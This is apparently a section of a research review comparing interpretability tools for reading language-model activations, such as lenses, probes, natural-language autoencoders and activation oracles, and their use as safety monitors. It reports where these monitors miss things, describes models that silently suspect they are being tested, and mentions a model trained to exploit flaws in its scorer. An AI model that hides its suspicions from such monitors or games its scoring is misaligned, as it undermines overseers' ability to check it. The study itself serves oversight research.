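These studies don't give a general rate at which local approximations mislead. The closest figure comes from Farnik and colleagues' experiment with Jacobian SAEs, described earlier, in which the derivative predicted the effect of a moderate change almost exactly for 97.7% of feature pairs. That result covers a single MLP and includes many pairs with almost no connection, so it can't be extended to a whole model.

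Hanna and colleagues found that plain gradients produced badly unfaithful circuits on two of six tasks in GPT2-small. In Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' table, attribution patching had a correlation below 0.5 in 7 of 24 combinations of model and component type, all on one task. These counts show that serious failures are not rare in these settings, but neither count measures the share of individual estimates that are wrong. Gurnee's factor of 2 to 4.5 compares average effects, so it is not an error rate either.

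Researchers could measure such a rate by patching randomly chosen components one at a time and counting how often the estimate has the wrong sign or is off by more than a factor of two. They would also need to use ordinary text, because most of these tests use prompts written to bring out one known behaviour. Kramár and colleagues did try one pair of unrelated passages, and attribution patching was only somewhat less effective at finding the important components there.

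## Tools that overseers use to read a model's activations

Overseers read a model's activations to learn what it represents or is about to do when its visible output may not reveal this. The tools for this differ in what their training tries to match:

| Tool | Training target |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | None |
| Tuned lens | The model's final output |
| Jacobian lens | None; researchers compute it from the model's derivatives |
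| Linear probe | Labels that people or another model supply |
| Natural-language autoencoder | The activation itself |
| Activation oracle | Answers to questions, and nearby text |
| Predictive concept decoder | The text that comes next, then answers to questions |

Tools that predict outputs or text from an activation face a looser requirement than an end-to-end SAE, whose reconstruction has to work inside the original model. Suppose $u$ and $v$ usually rise and fall together in the small network from the first section. A tool that predicts the answer could then rely on $u$, even though the network ignores it. An end-to-end SAE could not rely on $u$ this way, because the network's later layers would have to produce the answer from the SAE's reconstruction.

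### Reading a middle layer as a prediction

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, skips the remaining layers and applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix $W_U$ directly to an activation $a_\ell$ from layer $\ell$:

$$y_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(a_\ell)\big)$$

The logit lens often gives sensible tokens because each layer adds to the same residual stream. But it treats the later layers as if they added nothing. Suppose the lens gives two tokens logits of 1 and 0, and the later layers always add 2 to the second. The lens gives the first token a probability of 73%, but the model gives it 27%.

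In 2023, Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens to correct such errors. It adds a trained linear map at each layer:

$$y_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(A_\ell a_\ell + b_\ell)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_\ell = \text{KL}(y, y_\ell)$$

where $y$ is the model's final prediction. In the example, $b_\ell$ could learn the constant 2. Belrose and colleagues measured this kind of bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B by comparing how much probability the lens and the model gave each token on average. At most layers, the logit lens differed from the model by a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the smallest and largest of a set of finished Pythia models differed by less than 0.01 bits. The tuned lens had much less bias and predicted the next token better.

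The tuned lens has an end-to-end target, but its training signal does not pass through the later layers. Its map can therefore learn to do a step that the model does only in a later layer. For example, if a middle layer represents "capital of France" and a later layer looks up "Paris", the map could learn to go straight to "Paris", and the lens would show the answer before the model has looked it up.

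Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also uses one linear map per layer, computed by averaging the model's Jacobians over many token positions. In an October follow-up in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) say that some positions have very noisy gradients that corrupt the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and learns how much weight to give each one, which mostly means discarding the bad groups. They report that it finds the intermediate quantities in a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens does. They present this as an early result, and the claim doesn't cover the tuned lens.

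### Linear probes

A linear probe estimates the probability that an activation has some property, such as coming from a harmful request:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-w^\top a - b)}$$

Researchers choose $w$ and $b$ to fit labelled examples. The probe reads a single layer, so its input is local, but it neither reconstructs that layer nor predicts the model's output. Running it takes only one multiplication per number in the activation, far less compute than any of the other trained tools need.

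A probe can detect properties the model doesn't use. In the small network, a probe trained to report $u$ would be perfectly accurate even though $u$ never affects the answer. To find out whether the model uses a property, researchers have to change the activation along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes.

Whether a probe needs to read information that the model uses depends on the probe's purpose. A probe that detects requests for help with a cyberattack is useful even if the model does not use that information. A probe for deception is harder to interpret, since it might respond to a story about a liar as well as to a model that is lying.

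Google DeepMind uses probes in the public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) reports that existing designs generalized poorly from short inputs to long ones. New designs helped with length, but the probes also needed more varied training data to handle other changes, such as multi-turn conversations. Combining probes with a language model prompted to classify the same text gave the best accuracy for the compute used. This is good evidence that probes can be practical for detecting misuse, but much weaker evidence that they can detect a model's hidden intentions, for which reliable labels are harder to get.

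### Descriptions that must allow reconstruction

A probe answers only the question it was trained on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that needs no question. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. Both train to minimise

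$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor. This is the same-layer objective of an ordinary SAE, with text in place of a list of features. Gradients can't pass through a choice of words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that the reconstructor can use.

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true. Suppose the verbalizer labels every activation about chess "gardening" and the reconstructor learns to turn "gardening" into an activation about chess. The reconstruction could be perfect even though every description is false. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general argument that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

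The descriptions stay meaningful mostly because of how training begins. Both models first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation, and a penalty later discourages the verbalizer from moving far from that style. Without this first stage, some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction kept improving. The NLAs explained about 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations after the first stage, and 60 to 80% by the end of training.

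Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor wasn't relying on odd word choices. This test would not catch a consistent swap of meanings. If the descriptions always used gardening to stand for chess, the reconstructor could still recover the chess activations from a French description of gardening.

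Testing whether someone else can use the descriptions is a better check. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) did this with a separate language model that could see the descriptions but not the original text. The model classified properties of the text, such as topic and tense, with 79 to 86% accuracy, and picked the true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The words in the descriptions therefore mostly have their ordinary meanings.

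### False details in the descriptions

Most statements in these descriptions are nevertheless unsupported. Lek and colleagues had a language model split each description into statements and check them against the source text. For the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, 76 to 93% of statements were unsupported or contradicted, and these made up more than half of the descriptions' text.

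In one case, the source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gave it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but they correctly indicate that the text gives someone's real name, and two of the surnames resemble "Grizzell". That may be enough to help the reconstructor.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar pattern in their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. Statements about a text's general theme were right more often than specific ones, and false statements were usually still related to the subject. Statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore advise looking for repeated themes in the descriptions and not relying on single details.

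They also deleted statements one at a time and measured reconstruction again. Deleting true statements worsened reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, so the loss favours truth to some extent. But the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular statement was true.

More training doesn't reduce false statements, although this evidence suggests it should. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed about the same. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that the rate rose as reconstruction improved. An index combining false statements with writing defects correlated with reconstruction quality at 0.78 to 0.96. This shows that we can't use reconstruction quality as a measure of truthfulness. It doesn't show that better reconstruction causes more false statements, because any two quantities that rise during training will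 be correlated.

Lek and colleagues also identify information that the loss fails to reward. All activations have length one, and if $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that fit a description $z$, the lowest achievable expected loss is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z)\rVert_2$$

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "right or up" earns a reward because the two remaining possibilities average to $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, which gives a loss of 0.59. The description "right or left" also leaves two possibilities, but it earns no reward because they average to zero, which gives a loss of 2, the same as with no description.

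An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor uses the description to help remove the noise. The description "right or left" is then useful when the noisy copy lies between right and up, because it rules out "up". On three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in false statements. The new objective still rewards false statements that help predict the activation.

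A statement that the preceding text doesn't support isn't necessarily an error, because the activation may represent what the model expects to come next. This can't explain contradictions such as the singer's name. It also creates a problem for oversight, because the statements that matter most to overseers are about a model's thoughts, and there is no source text to check those against.

### Testing descriptions of hidden thoughts

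Fraser-Taliente and colleagues addressed this problem by changing things that ought to affect the model's beliefs. They studied whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, even when it didn't say so. For each transcript, they described the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's response and counted the model as suspecting a test if any description mentioned one.

Only 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work counted as aware of being tested, and both were conversations about designing tests. The measured rate of awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 real evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. The rate rose when researchers added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations, and fell when they subtracted it. Rewriting evaluation prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 cases.

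All three tests gave the expected result, which is fairly strong evidence that the descriptions reflect something real. The results are only weak evidence of how often the model suspects a test, because the method counts a transcript as aware if just one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, so a small error rate can have a large effect. If each description had a 1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 39% of transcripts would count as aware. The low rate on coding work suggests that such mistakes are much rarer there, but they could be more common on text that looks like an exam.

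They also tested whether descriptions relate to behaviour. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, a description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This worked about half the time, producing endings such as "a ferocious mouse". The result is better evidence for the description than reconstruction error is, though adding a "mouse" direction might make the model say "mouse" even if it had no plan.

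In another test, they took descriptions saying the model would be rewarded for even numbers and edited them to say it would be penalised. The model then gave more of the odd numbers that the user had asked for. Neither "odd" nor any particular number appeared in the edit, so simply promoting a word can't explain the result. But the behaviour was fragile and did not recur on Anthropic's public service.

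### Activation oracles

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to answer questions about activations inserted into its prompt. The training data contain about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to produce the tokens before or after the activations. Every training target is text, so the oracle never has to account for the whole activation.

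One test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle, trained only on activations from the original model, named the word 21% of the time. The best earlier method that reads activations, which was based on the logit lens, named it 4% of the time. On another task, where a larger model followed concealed instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%.

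The oracle only tied with an existing method at identifying what fine-tuning had changed in a model. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that it often gives wrong answers, and that it doesn't express uncertainty because it wasn't trained to.

An oracle can also succeed by working out the surrounding text and answering from that, a problem known as text inversion. Even if the answer is correct, an overseer who already has the text learns nothing new. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes this step explicit by using one tool to reconstruct the source text and a separate model to answer questions about it. The method recovered up to 17 percentage points more of the general meaning than the strongest alternative. It makes answers easier to check, but it is less suited to finding thoughts that the text doesn't contain.

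In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to discourage text inversion by training oracles on questions about the later part of a model's reasoning that are hard to answer from the earlier text alone. This and other changes raised the overall score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. But the oracles still made things up frequently, and even with extra training on specific tasks, they consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

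Some low scores also come from how researchers read the answers. On one test for flattery, an oracle almost always answered "No", so its accuracy was 50%. When Bauer and colleagues instead ranked the examples by the difference between its "Yes" and "No" logits, the AUROC was 0.83.

Sampling several answers helps identify unreliable ones. On a secret-word task, 46.6% of answers were correct overall. When Bauer and colleagues kept only cases where at least 80% of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were correct, but only 19.4% of cases remained. The filter therefore discards more correct answers than it keeps, which may be acceptable for an investigator but not for a monitor that must catch most problems.

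*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to estimate confidence on four oracles. When the possible answers were known in advance, scoring each one directly worked best. Otherwise, agreement among twenty samples gave the best-calibrated confidence. Asking the oracle to state its own confidence was useless on all four.

### Predictive concept decoders

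*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce, 2025) adds a step that people can inspect. An encoder reduces each activation to 16 active concepts out of 32,768, much like a TopK SAE. A decoder, a fine-tuned copy of the original model, receives only these concepts and must predict the text that follows. The encoder then stays frozen while the decoder learns to answer questions about what the model assumes about its user.

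In the main training stage, the decoder predicts the real continuation of web text, which the model did not write. The decoder therefore learns what information an activation contains about the text to come, whether or not the model uses that information. Huang and colleagues nevertheless describe this as training on the model's behaviour. They also tried training the decoder to match the model's own predictions, which gave slightly worse results.

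In one test, Llama 3.1 8B received harmful requests in various disguises, such as the contents of a dream. The researchers asked each tool what the model was thinking about. With the dream disguise, the concept decoder mentioned the harmful action 50% of the time, and every other method did so less than 30%. The results varied a lot between disguises. With another disguise, removing the 16-concept limit more than tripled the decoder's success rate, so the concepts had left out important information.

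The decoder can also give surprising explanations. When asked about the model's refusals of harmful requests, it mentioned legal liability about half the time, though the model's own output usually cited the user's safety. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of a strongly active concept mentioned legal contexts. Huang and colleagues treat this as independent support because a separate process wrote the description. But the decoder has access only to the concepts, so we would expect it to mention the law when a legal concept is active. The agreement shows that the decoder's answer came from the active concepts, but it doesn't show why the model refused.

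Their other example is better supported. When the model wrongly said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, the decoder mentioned dates about 30% of the time. Earlier researchers had corrected this error by suppressing neurons linked to dates, and that intervention is evidence that dates contributed to the error.

### Direct comparisons of the objectives

Huang and colleagues come closest to a matched comparison. They trained an SAE with a reconstruction loss, two SAEs with a KL loss, and their concept decoder's encoder on the same text, then estimated how well people could understand the features. The encoder scored highest with fewer than 36 million training tokens. With more data, the reconstruction SAE with 50 active features overtook it, while the scores of all the methods trained on predictions levelled off. The reconstruction SAE was also better at revealing a concept that the researchers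 had added to the activations.

But when they put this SAE in front of a decoder, the decoder answered questions about users poorly. A reconstruction loss may therefore produce features that are easier for people to read, while joint training produces features that work better for the decoder. The largest runs used only 144 million tokens, about a third of what Braun and colleagues used for GPT2-small, so more training could change which method does better.

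Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared reconstruction with text prediction as preparation for an activation oracle. They took NLA verbalizers from several points in training, along with models trained to reproduce the text before an activation, and taught both to answer questions. Both did better than an oracle with no preparation. Text prediction was often about as good as NLA training and took less compute, but after a lot of text-prediction training, some oracles ignored the question and reproduced the text instead. More NLA training did not reliably help either. Rewording a question could change scores by 10%, so small differences mean little.

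A tool can also reconstruct activations accurately but classify them poorly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a tool by Chalnev, similar to an NLA, whose descriptions were specific enough to identify the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but linear probes classified the same activations better than the tool.

Comparing finished tools can't isolate the effect of the objective, because the tools can differ in other ways too. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studies both an NLA and an activation oracle on Qwen2.5-7B, but the oracle uses its own published recipe and different training data. The paper also shows why such tests need controls. The researchers searched the descriptions of each fine-tuned model for a particular word, and "book" appeared in 40% of descriptions of models for which it was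 the wrong word.

The field lacks a test that compares reconstruction, question-answering and prediction losses by using each to train the same reader on the same activations, with equal compute. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) has a suitable way to score the reader's descriptions. It fills in the blanks of fixed story templates, so researchers know exactly what each text contains. They would still need interventions to find out which of those facts the model uses.

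### Monitors in use

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now gives more attention to tools that can help with safety soon. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

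Most published tests measure whether a tool can find something that researchers know is there, but a monitor has to find rare problems among ordinary traffic. If one conversation in 10,000 involves a real problem, a monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise more than 100 false alarms for each real problem it catches. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

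Text-producing tools are more useful when an investigator can follow up each lead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to find out why a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved oddly. Its developers had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers. Agents with an NLA could discover this without searching the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. The choice of layer mattered, though, because an NLA two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned some of the odd behaviours but not the scoring system behind them.

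Running an NLA on every token of a long conversation is also impractical, because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation. Someone therefore has to choose which tokens to examine. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but reading the text revealed this suspicion more often than the NLA did. The suspicion took up a small part of a long response, and the 50 tokens sampled at random for the NLA usually missed it. Even the NLA's descriptions for tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.
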